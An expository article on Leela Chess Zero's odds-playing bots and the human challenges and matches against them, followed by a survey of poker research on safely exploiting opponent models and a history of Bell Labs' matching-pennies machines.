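In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games against the bot that starts without its queen while its opponent starts without a knight. Entrants needed a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 and had to finish within 16 hours. According to Leela Chess Zero, the bot had scored over 86% after 300 games at 3+0 (three minutes per player, with no added time) or equivalent speeds, mostly against International Masters (the title just below grandmaster). Kaufman then allowed 3+1, which adds one second per move.

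Strong players then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Several grandmasters failed to win the prize before Xiong, who has a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won it with a total score of 20–14. Even he had a losing record on his first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and nobody else came close. Kaufman estimated the bot's performance rating at 3+1 as about 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale.

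The challenge ended as soon as somebody succeeded, so Xiong's score probably overstates his ability a little, but the extra second probably mattered too. The bot's performance was more than 100 points higher at the faster speeds, although practice may explain part of the gap, since most of the slower games came later. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, which gives a player with three minutes and no increment about two and a half seconds per move.

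A second challenge, with both of Leela's knights missing, opened on 21 March 2026 at 3+0. This time, a player needed an overall plus score with at least ten wins to collect the prize. Kaufman thought winning it would probably take another player of Xiong's class, but he wasn't sure, because the International Master Kacper Drozdowski had just beaten the bot convincingly in test games at 3+1.

### How the bots play

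Leela's odds bots mostly avoid exchanges, even when this leaves them with a worse position. A typical example with Black is 1.e4 Nc6 2.d4 f6 3.d5 Nd8, in which the knight retreats to the back rank and every piece stays on the board. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* adds that the bot steers toward pawn structures people rarely meet, such as those that arise when the g-pawn advances early in the Spanish Opening.

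In the forum discussion of Nakamura's rook-odds match, one poster suggested that such play works well against people but probably not against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that the side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. He also reported that it made little difference whether the opponent was a 2500-rated person or a human-like bot of equal strength.

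The rule has exceptions. Sadler noticed that Leela often trades pieces if this makes the opponent's remaining pieces less active. In a game from March 2024, Leela was missing a knight but still traded off the bishop that defended Black's king, then gained space by advancing its kingside pawns. When Black tried to return the extra piece for a pawn to free his position, Leela ignored the offer and castled. Black had more material for most of the game, but his last bishop and knights had almost no useful squares, and he resigned on move 37.

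At queen-for-knight odds, the bot often aims for a closed position, in which the opponent can't make progress without giving some material back. Its openings become more normal as the handicap shrinks. With only a knight missing, Leela plays many standard lines, presumably because it needs fewer mistakes from its opponent.

Blass suggested a position to distinguish Leela's odds bot from other engines. Black's king on g8 is in check from a queen on a8. Black can block with the rook on e8, where White takes it, or move the king to g7 and allow a forced checkmate that begins with a queen sacrifice. Blass found that Komodo Dragon gave up the rook, as the Soviet program Kaissa once did in the same position. He believed that the odds bot would move the king.

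Brunetti (2024) objected in the same thread that Black is lost either way, even if White misses the mate. Kaufman replied that giving up the rook amounts to resigning, while even a grandmaster might overlook the sacrifice, and that a 1% chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001% chance. Ordinary engines postpone the mate because their search assumes that White will find it.

Brunetti's objection has some force, since White doesn't need the mate to win. The king move works only if White misses the mate and then goes wrong again, perhaps several times. But the bot also needs repeated mistakes from its opponent at the start of every queen-odds game, and it has won many of those games. Between November 2024 and late January 2025 it played 446 one-minute games with White against opponents whose Lichess bullet ratings were above 3000. It won 338, drew 50 and lost 58.

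### How much depends on the clock

Almost all the odds engines' striking results come from fast games. Navara and Liang both did better when they had more time. In December 2024 Blass listed 16 accounts that had recently beaten the rook-odds bot. Of the 14 for which he gave a time control, only three had won at 3+2, although most games against the bot are blitz.

Kaufman used the Jerusalem event to compare Leela's performance in blitz and classical chess. Since February 2025, players from the world's top 50 had scored 9 wins, 11 draws and 39 losses against it at rook odds, mostly at 3+2. Their average rating was 2714, which gave Leela a performance rating of 2909. In Jerusalem its performance rating was 2321, nearly 600 points lower. The gap in playing quality between blitz and classical chess is usually estimated at about 500 points, so Kaufman inferred that odds games widen it.

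The extra 100 points may not be real. The two groups were different people, and Leela did better in Jerusalem against the stronger players. The gap between the blitz figure and its 2417 against titled players is 492, almost exactly the usual estimate. If the juniors in the field were underrated, the gap would be smaller still. We can safely conclude that slow time controls lower the bot's performance by several hundred points, roughly as much as they would for any player who kept moving at the same speed while the opponent got more time.

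Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, thought the fast games proved nothing because people make "dumb errors of blindness" at that speed. Kaufman replied in *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026) that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that undetectable cheating becomes easier as games get longer. He compared a strong grandmaster at 3+1 to a 2200-rated player at 30+10. On this view, blitz results are still informative about a weaker level of human play.

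Whittington asked for examples of the more impressive wins, but Kaufman hadn't had time to collect any. Kaufman said it is hard to separate these automatically from wins that came from simple blunders, because many people blunder only after a long defence has used up their time. He conceded that a loss at full queen odds usually does require a fairly obvious blunder.

Players short of time can lose winning positions. In the fourth game of Navara's match, Leela broke through in the centre on move 39. Navara, playing Black, was still winning, but he had very little time and needed precise moves, and his position fell apart.

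### Would an ordinary engine do as well?

The results above show that Leela's odds bots are very strong. These results alone don't show how much of that strength comes from tuning for human opponents, because engines in general have improved enormously since Rybka.

In *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odd* (2022), Kaufman reported two 1,000-game blitz matches that give some idea of how much general strength helps an engine giving knight odds. The opponent was an old version of Rybka. Stockfish scored 29.25%, and Komodo Dragon with a special network scored 37%, a difference of about 60 Elo. Both scores would have seemed impossible in 2008. The results may not carry over to human opponents, because Rybka doesn't make the mistakes a person makes.

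The clearest comparison against human players is between Komodo Dragon and Leela. At the same handicap and time control, Dragon scored a third of the points against grandmasters, while Leela scored 83% against Lenderman, who was strong enough that Komodo's team had once declined to offer him a full knight. Dragon was already far stronger than any human at ordinary chess, so greater general strength probably does not explain the difference. However, Leela's score comes from an unofficial match against one player.

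Navara's and Liang's results can be used to compare two kinds of tuning. Navara faced the contempt version and Liang faced the odds network. Together they won four of their 16 games at 3+2, and Navara won all four. If the two players and the two bots had been equally strong, the chance of Navara getting all four wins would be below 1%. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes the difference to the odds network, but the players also prepared differently, and the opening book may have differed too. Hardware is an unlikely explanation, since Navara's opponent lost those games despite running on four powerful graphics cards.

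The bots' ratings also rose sharply. With contempt alone, they performed at about 2250 on Lichess at queen for knight and 1800 at full queen odds, according to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. By 2026, Kaufman put the queen-for-knight rating at about 2800. Some of that increase is because the early figures came from rapid games and the later one from blitz. The network doesn't account for all of the rest, since the rook-odds bot was still using a year-old network as of December 2025 and its recent progress had come from changes to the search.

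The developers haven't reported a proper test, in which the same grandmasters would play an ordinary Leela network and an odds network in random order, with the same opening book, search limit and time control. Kaufman says the odds bots are far better than normal engines at odds play, but he bases this on games against human-like bots.

Most of the figures come from the people who build and run the bots, but outsiders can and do check them because the games are public on Lichess. Kaufman once wrote that nobody had an even score against the knight-odds bot at any time control, and mentioned an anonymous grandmaster who had lost 5.5–4.5. Blass looked up the games and found that one of the losses was at blitz, so the score at 15+5 was 4.5–4.5. Kaufman accepted the correction. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) also reported Nakamura's 14–2 defeat.

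Selection bias is a bigger problem. Kaufman complained that few strong grandmasters would take the time for rapid games, "instead preferring to lose at blitz", so the record contains more games at the faster speeds that favor the bot. Some volunteers also take the games lightly. Nakamura talked to his audience throughout, although Kaufman pointed out that he regularly wins online tournaments that way.

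### How people exploit the bots

Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of Leela's games by hand. He settled on solid opening setups and five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses, and watch the clock. The bot plays for nearly the opposite. In his best games, he traded the right pieces and blocked every pawn advance, denying Leela the complications it needed.

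The five people who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem did so by trading pieces to reach winning endgames. Weaker players often can't force the trades, and Nakamura complained that he couldn't either.

An alternative is to exploit the bot's habits. In *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, a Candidate Master who plays as ArnieChipmunk describes doing this over almost a thousand games. He noticed that Leela often played the Center Game (1.e4 e5 2.d4 exd4 3.Qxd4), an opening on which he had written a book. One line led to an endgame in which he had returned the extra piece for a pawn and should still have been winning. He lost it repeatedly, but Leela kept following the same plan, which wasn't the best defence according to Stockfish, so he could correct one mistake per attempt. He resigned almost all games that didn't reach this line within a few moves.

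Eventually he won, but his total score was barely 1%, so exploiting the bot this way took many losses. The win still shows a weakness of playing for human errors. The bot's defence relied on him making a mistake somewhere, and he had practised until he could avoid one. An engine that varied its plans more, or learned from its games, would have been much harder to beat this way.

He later also beat Leela when it started without its queenside knight, this time by making the game sharper. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* explains that the knight-odds bot follows ordinary opening theory, which is risky in lines where the position opens quickly and a missing piece matters most. He chose the Philidor Countergambit (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 f5), which has a terrible reputation in normal chess, and Leela went into a line where the 19th-century champion Paul Morphy had found a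 rook sacrifice for Black. The win only seems to contradict Navara's rule about simple positions. Complications favour the engine because people have to work them out during the game, and Leela's opponent had done most of that work in advance.

Repeating moves is the easiest way for a human to draw against Leela's odds bot. According to Leela Chess Zero, the bot "assumes" an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the bot's expected score against such a player is only 40% from the current position, it accepts a draw, even when the real opponent is 400 points weaker and the bot's expected score against them is about 87%. Kaufman says this is why Leela performed better against stronger opponents in Jerusalem, since weaker players take the early draw and stronger ones play on.

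Father, the forum member quoted earlier, does this systematically by building a wall of pawns and then moving his king back and forth. In December 2024 he played ten games at 3+2 against the queen-for-knight bot, drawing nine and losing one, a better score than most International Masters managed against the later version. At rook odds in July 2025, he drew five games and lost nine. One of the draws lasted 125 moves, and he spent most of the last hundred moving his king between g1 and h1. He had a Lichess rating of 2082, so the bot should have declined all of these draws, but it had no setting that identified its opponent.

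## Exploiting an opponent model in poker and similar games

A chess engine that starts a queen down has no guaranteed result to protect, so it can freely take risks based on its model of the opponent. In two-player poker, however, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average when the players alternate seats, and any attempt to exploit the opponent puts that guarantee at risk. Poker researchers have therefore worked out how much a program can gain from exploitation for a given amount of risk.

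### How poker differs from chess

Much of this research uses heads-up limit Texas Hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear during the hand. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, both players show their cards and the better hand wins the pot.

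A good poker player has to randomize her play. If she bet only with strong hands, her opponent would fold whenever she bet, so she has to bluff some of the time, and unpredictably. A poker strategy is therefore a long list of the probabilities of folding, calling and raising at each information set, meaning all the situations that a player can't tell apart given her own cards and the betting so far.

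The size of a win also matters, which makes weak opponents more valuable than in chess. The AAAI Computer Poker Competition, a yearly contest between programs, had an event that rewarded total winnings. Johanson and Bowling (2009) note in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that the event's two most recent winners had lost to some opponents but took enough money from the weakest ones to finish first.

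Researchers measure results in millibets, or thousandths of a bet, per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and a strong player can hope to win about 50. Luck makes results vary much more than this, with a standard deviation of about 6,000 millibets a hand, so it can take more than a million hands to establish that one player is 10 millibets a hand better than another.

Hidden cards make it hard to learn how an opponent plays. A chess program can count how often he chooses each move in a position, but a poker program often doesn't know which cards he held when he acted, because they stay hidden when either player folds. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) argues that existing methods fail to model even an opponent who never changes his strategy in a small two-player game.

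A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose an opponent has a strong hand half the time and a weak hand half the time, and sometimes bets 1 into a pot of 2. The player facing him holds a middling hand that beats only the weak hand. She has folded to every bet so far, so she knows only that he bets 60% of the time. He might be betting all his strong hands and a fifth of his weak ones, or four fifths of his strong hands and two fifths of his weak ones.

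In the first case, one bet in six is a bluff, and calling loses a third of a bet on average. In the second, one bet in three is a bluff, and calling wins a third of a bet on average. She can't distinguish the two cases without calling, which loses money on average in the first.

### What a wrong model costs

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how badly a best response to one opponent can lose to another. They typically observed a target program for five million hands, playing it against a simple opponent that called or raised at random, to see as many of the target's decisions as possible. A person playing 200 hands an hour would need 25,000 hours to play that many.

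The opponent model recorded how often the target folded, called or raised in each situation, and assumed that it would call where there were no observations. A best response to this model was then computed in a simplified version of the game, which treats similar hands as identical and so reduces about 10<sup>18</sup> game states to about 6 billion.

Researchers built a best response to each of seven targets and played it against all seven, as well as against CFR5, a program close to equilibrium. Every best response beat its own target. A60, a failed experiment in exploitative play, lost 2,170 millibets a hand to its best response, nearly three times what it would have lost by folding every time.

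But the strategy that beat A60 so heavily lost to every other program, by between 305 and 701 millibets. The best responses to the other six targets all lost to A60, even though A60 was a very weak program. CFR5 beat A60 by 93 millibets without any information about it.

Even a small error in the opponent model considerably reduced winnings. Two of the targets, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 millibets a hand against S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the strategy computed for S1239 itself.

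A best response is fragile because it doesn't hedge. In the betting example, it calls every time if the model's estimate of the share of bluffs is slightly above a quarter, and folds every time if the estimate is slightly below. A small error in one estimated frequency can therefore reverse the decision, and a poker strategy contains a huge number of such decisions.

### A better compromise than flipping a coin

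The simplest way to limit the damage is to flip a biased coin before each game and play either the best response or the equilibrium strategy. Johanson and Bowling use this method as a baseline. The rock-paper-scissors opponent who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, shows why it is wasteful.

In rock-paper-scissors played for 1 point a round, always throwing paper earns an average of 1/4 a round against an opponent who throws rock 25 percentage points more often than scissors, but it loses 1 a round if he switches to always throwing scissors. Choosing uniformly at random averages 0 whatever he does. A player who throws paper with probability 1/3 and otherwise chooses uniformly at random ends up throwing paper 5/9 of the time and rock and scissors 2/9 each. She earns an average of 1/12 a round if he doesn't change his play, and loses an average of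 at most 1/3 a round if he does.

Now suppose that she throws rock 1/3 of the time, paper 2/3 and scissors never. Rock breaks even against this opponent, so she makes

$$\tfrac13\times 0+\tfrac23\times\tfrac14=\tfrac16$$

An opponent who switched to scissors would beat her paper and lose to her rock, so she would lose 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 a round. An opponent who switched to paper would beat her rock and tie with her paper, so she would again lose 1/3 a round. The worst case is the same as with the coin, but she earns twice as much.

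The coin-flip mixture throws scissors two ninths of the time, the worst choice against someone who throws so much rock. Those throws protect her fully against paper, but she has already accepted a loss of 1/3 against scissors. The better compromise loses 1/3 against both paper and scissors.

No strategy can earn more at this level of risk. If she throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $q$ and $s$, she earns $(q-s)/4$ against the predictable opponent, but loses $q-r$ against constant scissors and $r-s$ against constant paper. If neither loss exceeds 1/3, their sum, $q-s$, is at most 2/3, so she earns at most 1/6 against the predictable opponent.

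In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) introduced the term ε-safe for a strategy whose worst-case result is at most ε below the value of the game. The aim is to find the ε-safe strategy that does best against the opponent model. Their method for computing this strategy was too slow for large games, and they applied it only to rock-paper-scissors.

### The restricted Nash response

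Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling found a way to compute such compromises for poker. In their modified game, a biased coin decides how the opponent plays each hand. With probability $p$, he must follow the model. Otherwise he can play as he likes, and he knows the program's strategy. The program doesn't see how the coin lands. Its equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response.

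Write $\sigma$ for the program's strategy, $\hat\sigma$ for the model, $\tau$ for whatever the free opponent does and $u$ for the program's average winnings. The modified game is still zero-sum, so its equilibrium strategy is the one that maximises

$$p\,u(\sigma,\hat\sigma)+(1-p)\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau)$$

The minimum is what the program gets against the opponent who punishes it most. By definition, this is the value of the original game, $v$, minus the strategy's exploitability $\varepsilon(\sigma)$. The program is therefore maximising

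$$p\,u(\sigma,\hat\sigma)+(1-p)\bigl(v-\varepsilon(\sigma)\bigr)$$

A restricted Nash response is the best response to the model among all strategies that are no more exploitable than it is. If another of these strategies won more against the model, it would have a higher total, so the restricted Nash response would not have been the maximum. Setting $p=0$ gives equilibrium play, and $p=1$ gives a best response to the model.

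In the rock-paper-scissors example, uniform play has a total of 0, the rock-and-paper compromise has $p/6-(1-p)/3$, and always-paper has $p/4-(1-p)$. Uniform play is best when $p$ is below 2/3, the compromise is best between 2/3 and 8/9, and always-paper is best above 8/9. At $p=0.85$, the total for always-paper is still positive, at 0.06, but the compromise has 0.09.

Any program that can compute an equilibrium can solve the modified game, since only the rules have changed. The poker versions took less than a day to solve on a single processor. Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ separately for each target so that the response's exploitability was about 100 millibets a hand. The table gives average winnings in the full game. The last two columns show each response's worst result against any program other than its target.

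| Target | CFR5 won | Best response won | Restricted response won | Best response's worst | Restricted response's worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −231 | −23 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −97 | −28 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −701 | −45 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −557 | −29 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | −89 | −20 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −109 | −24 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | −50 | −11 |

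Against the two very weak programs, A60 and A80, the restricted responses missed most of the possible winnings because of the cap on risk, though they still won six or seven times as much as CFR5. Against the other five, they won at least 62% as much as the best response, and their worst result was a loss of 28 to CFR5. One restricted response did better than the best response to the same target, which is possible because both were computed for an approximate model in a simplified game.

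The restricted responses were also less sensitive to small errors in the model. Against S1239, the response computed for S1399 won only 6 millibets less than the one computed for S1239. A strategy that has to guard against a free opponent can't rely on accidental details of the model, so it mainly exploits weaknesses that similar programs share.

In a second experiment, Johanson and colleagues gave a program four restricted responses to choose from, and during each 1,000-hand match it shifted towards whichever was winning. The program won more than CFR5 did against two competition programs that had not been used to build it. A version that chose among four best responses did poorly against the same two opponents. Some weaknesses are therefore common enough to exploit without an accurate model of the individual opponent.

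Lucario6607's mixed search for Leela somewhat resembles this method, but the developers have no way to compute exploitability in chess, so they have to tune the mixture by trial and error.

### Trusting the model only where there are observations

A restricted Nash response is the best compromise if the opponent model is correct. Johanson and Bowling tested what happens when the program must build that model from a limited number of games. Their target, similar to an earlier program called Orange, bet too aggressively but was otherwise close to equilibrium. No opponent playing the same simplified game could win more than 28 millibets a hand from the target.

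As $p$ increased, the response won more against the model but began to do markedly worse against the real program. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, a higher $p$ made the response both easier to exploit and less successful against the program. It ended up doing worse than equilibrium play, which ignores the opponent.

A million games in which the target played against itself were useless, because the target avoided many situations that a different opponent could create. In those situations the model always called by default, so the response exploited a habit that the target didn't have.

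A single value of $p$ applies the same confidence to every part of the model. In practice, a program may have seen an opponent's first decision in a hand thousands of times and a particular decision in the last round only once. Johanson and Bowling's data-biased response sets the confidence separately for each information set $I$. When the opponent reaches $I$, the probability that he takes action $a$ is

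$$P(I)\,\hat\sigma(I,a)+\bigl(1-P(I)\bigr)\,\tau(I,a)$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is again the model and $\tau$ is whatever a free opponent would choose. As before, the program solves the modified game and plays its side of the equilibrium.

One of their rules for setting the confidence uses the number of observations $n_I$ and a constant $s$:

$$P(I)=P_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{n_I+s}$$

With $s=1$ and $P_{\max}=1$, the model's weight is 50% after one observation and 90% after nine. With no observations, the weight is zero and the program prepares for the strongest possible opponent, so it doesn't need an assumed default action.

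This rule also has a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian's prior belief about the opponent counts as much as a certain number of imaginary observations. With $P_{\max}=1$, the data-biased response is the strategy that does best under the least favourable prior equivalent to at most $s$ observations.

Rock-paper-scissors has only one decision, so the earlier thresholds for $p$ apply directly. If $s=10$ and the opponent has thrown exactly half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, the player should start to deviate from uniform play after 20 rounds and throw only paper after 80.

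In the poker tests, three of the four rules for setting confidence avoided the earlier decline against the real program, even at full confidence. The fourth gave full weight to any situation that came up even once in the program's observed games, so small samples still distorted its responses. With 100 or 1,000 observed games, the data-biased responses gained very little, but they also became only slightly more exploitable as long as $P_{\max}$ was below 1. They also made some use of the self-play games.

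In these tests, each observed game revealed both players' cards, even if one of them had folded. A program at a real poker table gets less information from the same number of hands, and that information is biased because players only show hands they didn't fold.

### Staking an opponent's mistakes

Both methods risk earning less than the value of the game. In an early paper, Tuomas Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried conjectured that every exploitative program must take this risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes how they disproved this in 2015. Some of an opponent's mistakes benefit a program even while it plays an equilibrium strategy, and the program can later risk what it gained from them.

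Ganzfried and Sandholm call these mistakes gifts. An opponent gives a gift when he plays a strategy that is not a best response to one of the program's equilibrium strategies, and so does worse against it than he had to.

Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, meaning mistakes that lose on average to equilibrium play, because every throw averages 0 against uniform random play. An opponent who throws only rock may be luring the program into throwing paper, and he loses nothing on average by doing this while the program plays uniformly.

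Winning a round by luck doesn't make the risk safe, either. Suppose the program plays uniformly in the first round and, if it wins, which happens a third of the time, throws paper in the second. An opponent who knows this method will respond to the paper with scissors. The program then loses an average of 1/3 over the sequence, which is below the game's value of 0.

If the opponent also has a fourth option, a blank that loses to rock, paper and scissors, the value of the game is still 0, because a sensible opponent never plays it. If he does play it, uniform play earns 1 whichever throw the program made. This gift lets the program throw paper for one round, or use the rock-and-paper compromise for at least three, with no risk of ending below 0 on average.

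The general method keeps a running balance $k$, which starts at 0. In each round, the program may use any strategy whose exploitability is no greater than $k$, and chooses the one that does best against its model of the opponent. After seeing the opponent's action $a_t$, it updates the balance:

$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\sigma_t,a_t)-v$$

The term $u(\sigma_t,a_t)$ is the program's average result against that action over its own random choices, so it excludes luck in those choices. The balance can't become negative because the program never risks more than $k$. Since the balance is the sum of what the program has earned above the game's value, the program's total can't fall below that value.

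The balance grows when exploitation works. If the program has a balance of 1 and plays the rock-and-paper compromise against an opponent who throws rock, its balance rises by 2/3. A single gift can therefore be enough to start, and the program can then risk its gains on further exploitation. An opponent who wants to lure the program into a trap must first lose the amount that the program will risk.

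McCracken and Bowling had used a similar balance but added a small allowance every round, so the program could exploit opponents who gave no gifts. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of an infinitely long match. Another version, which Jeary and Turrini adapt, plays an equilibrium strategy until the balance covers the full risk of a best response.

Safe exploitation is harder to apply in poker, even though opponents can give many gifts, such as folding a hand that can't lose. How much an opponent loses by an action depends on his cards, and Jeary and Turrini's main algorithm assumes that the program sees them at the end of every hand. The original algorithms also need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for the larger forms of poker.

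Jeary and Turrini deal with the second problem by lowering the guarantee. They replace $v$ with the worst-case result of whatever approximate equilibrium strategy the program already has. The program can then exploit its opponent without taking on more risk than it already had. They tested this on simplified forms of poker. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) uses a related standard and also aims to keep exploitation effective when the opponent model is inaccurate.

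### The case for equilibrium play

In 2017 Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Sandholm developed at Carnegie Mellon University, beat leading professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em. This is the best-known success in two-player poker, and it didn't depend on exploiting opponents. Players choose their own bet sizes in this version, which gives it about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Jeary and Turrini put the figure for chess at roughly 10<sup>43</sup>.

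Libratus computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified game and refined it during each hand. It didn't model the individual professionals, but between sessions it used their bets to fill gaps in its own strategy for bet sizes that the simplified game left out.

An equilibrium strategy can still win a lot from imperfect opponents. CFR5 beat all seven programs in the table, by 17 to 123 millibets a hand, without any information about them. Rock-paper-scissors is a misleading comparison because uniform play makes every throw equally good for the opponent. Against an equilibrium strategy in poker, many actions are clearly worse than others, and a player loses by folding a very strong hand or calling with a hopeless one.

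Other errors lose money only if an opponent deviates from equilibrium to exploit them. In the earlier betting example, if exactly a quarter of an opponent's bets are bluffs, a player with a middling hand breaks even whether she calls or folds, so she could fold every such hand without losing anything to him. A program that noticed this habit could bluff far more often and win money that equilibrium play would not.

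The table suggests how much of the possible winnings an equilibrium strategy misses. CFR5 won only 4% as much from A60 as the best response did. Against the three S programs, which were close to equilibrium, it won between half and two thirds as much. There is also less to gain from such opponents in absolute terms, since a best response to S2298 won only 33 millibets a hand. Professionals are likely to be closer to the S programs than to A60, and no program will have data on them from five million hands against a random opponent. They also change their strategies when they realise somebody is exploiting them.

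The argument for equilibrium play is weaker when opponents play badly and don't improve. Davis (2015) points to extensive evidence that exploitability can correlate poorly with one-on-one results, because it doesn't measure how likely a strategy is to face the opponent who would exploit it most.

The theoretical guarantee of at least breaking even doesn't extend to games with more than two players. Pluribus, also by Brown and Sandholm, still beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. It too learned by self-play and didn't adapt to individual opponents.

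A three-player game in which each player chooses heads or tails shows what can go wrong. If one player differs from the other two, he pays each of them 1, and if all three match, nobody pays. When everyone chooses at random, each player averages 0 and nobody can improve by changing, so this is an equilibrium.

Suppose two of the players always choose heads. The third continues with his equilibrium strategy, matches them half the time and pays 2 the other half, for an average loss of 1 a round. The other two needn't have conspired or studied him. They are playing their strategies from a different equilibrium, in which everyone chooses heads. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because combining strategies from different equilibria always produces another equilibrium.

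*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) says that equilibrium has no compelling theoretical justification outside two-player zero-sum games. Jeary and Turrini write that researchers don't know which strategy should count as optimal even in very small games with more than two players. The evidence for Pluribus's approach is therefore its results, which depend partly on how its opponents played.

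### Exploitative responses in large games

Computing a restricted Nash response means solving the whole game again whenever the opponent model changes. This is impossible for a game the size of no-limit hold'em, so programs for such games search only part of the way ahead. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) combined restricted responses with this search. The program learns a single value function for the game, which estimates results from the positions where the search stops. It can then respond to a new opponent model during play.

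The value function assumes that both sides play perfectly from then on, so the program can exploit only mistakes that fall within its search. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates the problem with a version of Battleships in which each player hides a one-square ship on a board of four squares. The opponent in this example always fires at the top-left square last, so a player who hides her ship there always wins.

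When the older method looked one or two of the opponent's moves ahead, it won 25% of games, which is what equilibrium play guarantees. It couldn't connect its choice of hiding place with a mistake that came later. When it looked three moves ahead, it found the right square and won every game. Milec and colleagues' method won every game at all depths.

In this method, each player chooses from a small portfolio of complete strategies when the search reaches its limit. As in any restricted Nash response, there are two copies of the game. In one, the opponent is free and picks from his portfolio. In the other, the opponent is predictable, and the program replaces his portfolio with the opponent model and estimates the result by sampling ways the game might continue.

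The new method helps most when opponents make their mistakes late. Milec and colleagues tested it at $p=1$ in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with two betting rounds, against opponents with simple fixed habits. The method's winnings rose from 1 to 2.3 against an opponent that played passively in the first round and aggressively in the second, and from 1 to 4.2 against a variant that also folded to bets in the second round. Against 1,000 randomly generated strategies, winnings rose only from 2.48 to 2.54.

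The method also worked on a five-by-five Battleships board with more than 10<sup>50</sup> possible histories, where it again found that the opponent neglected one corner. When the opponent fired at that corner 5% of the time, the method found the best hiding place in 83 of 100 trials with one sampled continuation per position, and in all 100 with five.

Leela's odds networks address a similar problem in chess, since their value output already accounts for some of the mistakes people make beyond the point where the search stops. Milec and colleagues' method can switch to a new opponent model without retraining, whereas an odds network has one kind of opponent built in.

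The small portfolio weakens the protection against strong opponents because the free opponent can punish the program only with strategies in the portfolio. In Leduc hold'em, the method couldn't produce an unexploitable strategy at any setting. With a complete portfolio it would compute an exact restricted Nash response, but a complete portfolio for a medium-sized game of Battleships would contain about 10<sup>25</sup> strategies. The method also takes the opponent model as given.

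Two papers from 2026 combine learning about the opponent with responding to them. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, the program updates its counts of the opponent's actions and its model after each hand, then computes a new restricted response. It sets $p$ according to its confidence in the model and, as in a data-biased response, applies the restriction at each information set. The paper calculates exactly how much each hand's strategy earns above the equilibrium value, so the luck of the cards doesn't affect the results.

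*AlphaExploitem* (2026) instead trains a neural network to adapt as it plays. The network learns by playing against a league of strong earlier versions of itself. The aim is to exploit weak opponents while staying close to equilibrium against good ones. The tests used Leduc hold'em and three-card Kuhn poker, with deliberately flawed hand-written strategies as the weak opponents. This training doesn't by itself limit how much the network can lose to an opponent unlike any in its league, whereas solving a restricted game includes that limit in the calculation.

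## Experiments in learned exploitation: human choosers and Go programs

Poker programs need a lot of data to exploit an opponent because a poker strategy consists of many separate decisions. In matching pennies, each player makes only one decision, secretly choosing heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Choosing at random with equal probability guarantees an even result on average, but people are bad at producing random sequences. Machines have exploited this since the 1950s.

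### The guessing machines at Bell Laboratories

At Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine out of relays (electrically operated switches) to play matching pennies against their colleagues. Hagelbarger wrote in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) that he built his because a computer that could adjust to its surroundings might be useful to the telephone industry, which served many people whose needs kept changing.

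*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules of both machines. Hagelbarger's, called SEER, tries to match its opponent's choice. It classifies the current situation by three facts: whether it won the play before last, whether it then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it won the last play. SEER keeps a counter for each of the eight possible situations, adding one when repeating would have won and subtracting one when changing would have won. The counter stops at +3 and −3, so old observations soon lose their influence.

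SEER also stores its results from the last two times it was in each situation. If it won both times, it follows the counter. If it won once, it follows the counter with probability 3/4, and if it lost both times, it chooses at random.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, report that SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%. Random choices would have won about 4,898, with a standard deviation of about 50. SEER's advantage was small, but it wasn't luck, because its total was more than six standard deviations above chance.

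Shannon's machine used about half as many relays and tracked the opponent's behaviour instead of its own. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes the rules from his memo. The machine again distinguishes eight situations, depending on whether the person won or lost, then repeated or changed his choice, then won or lost again. If he did the same thing the last two times he was in a situation, the machine predicts that he will do it again. Otherwise it chooses at random.

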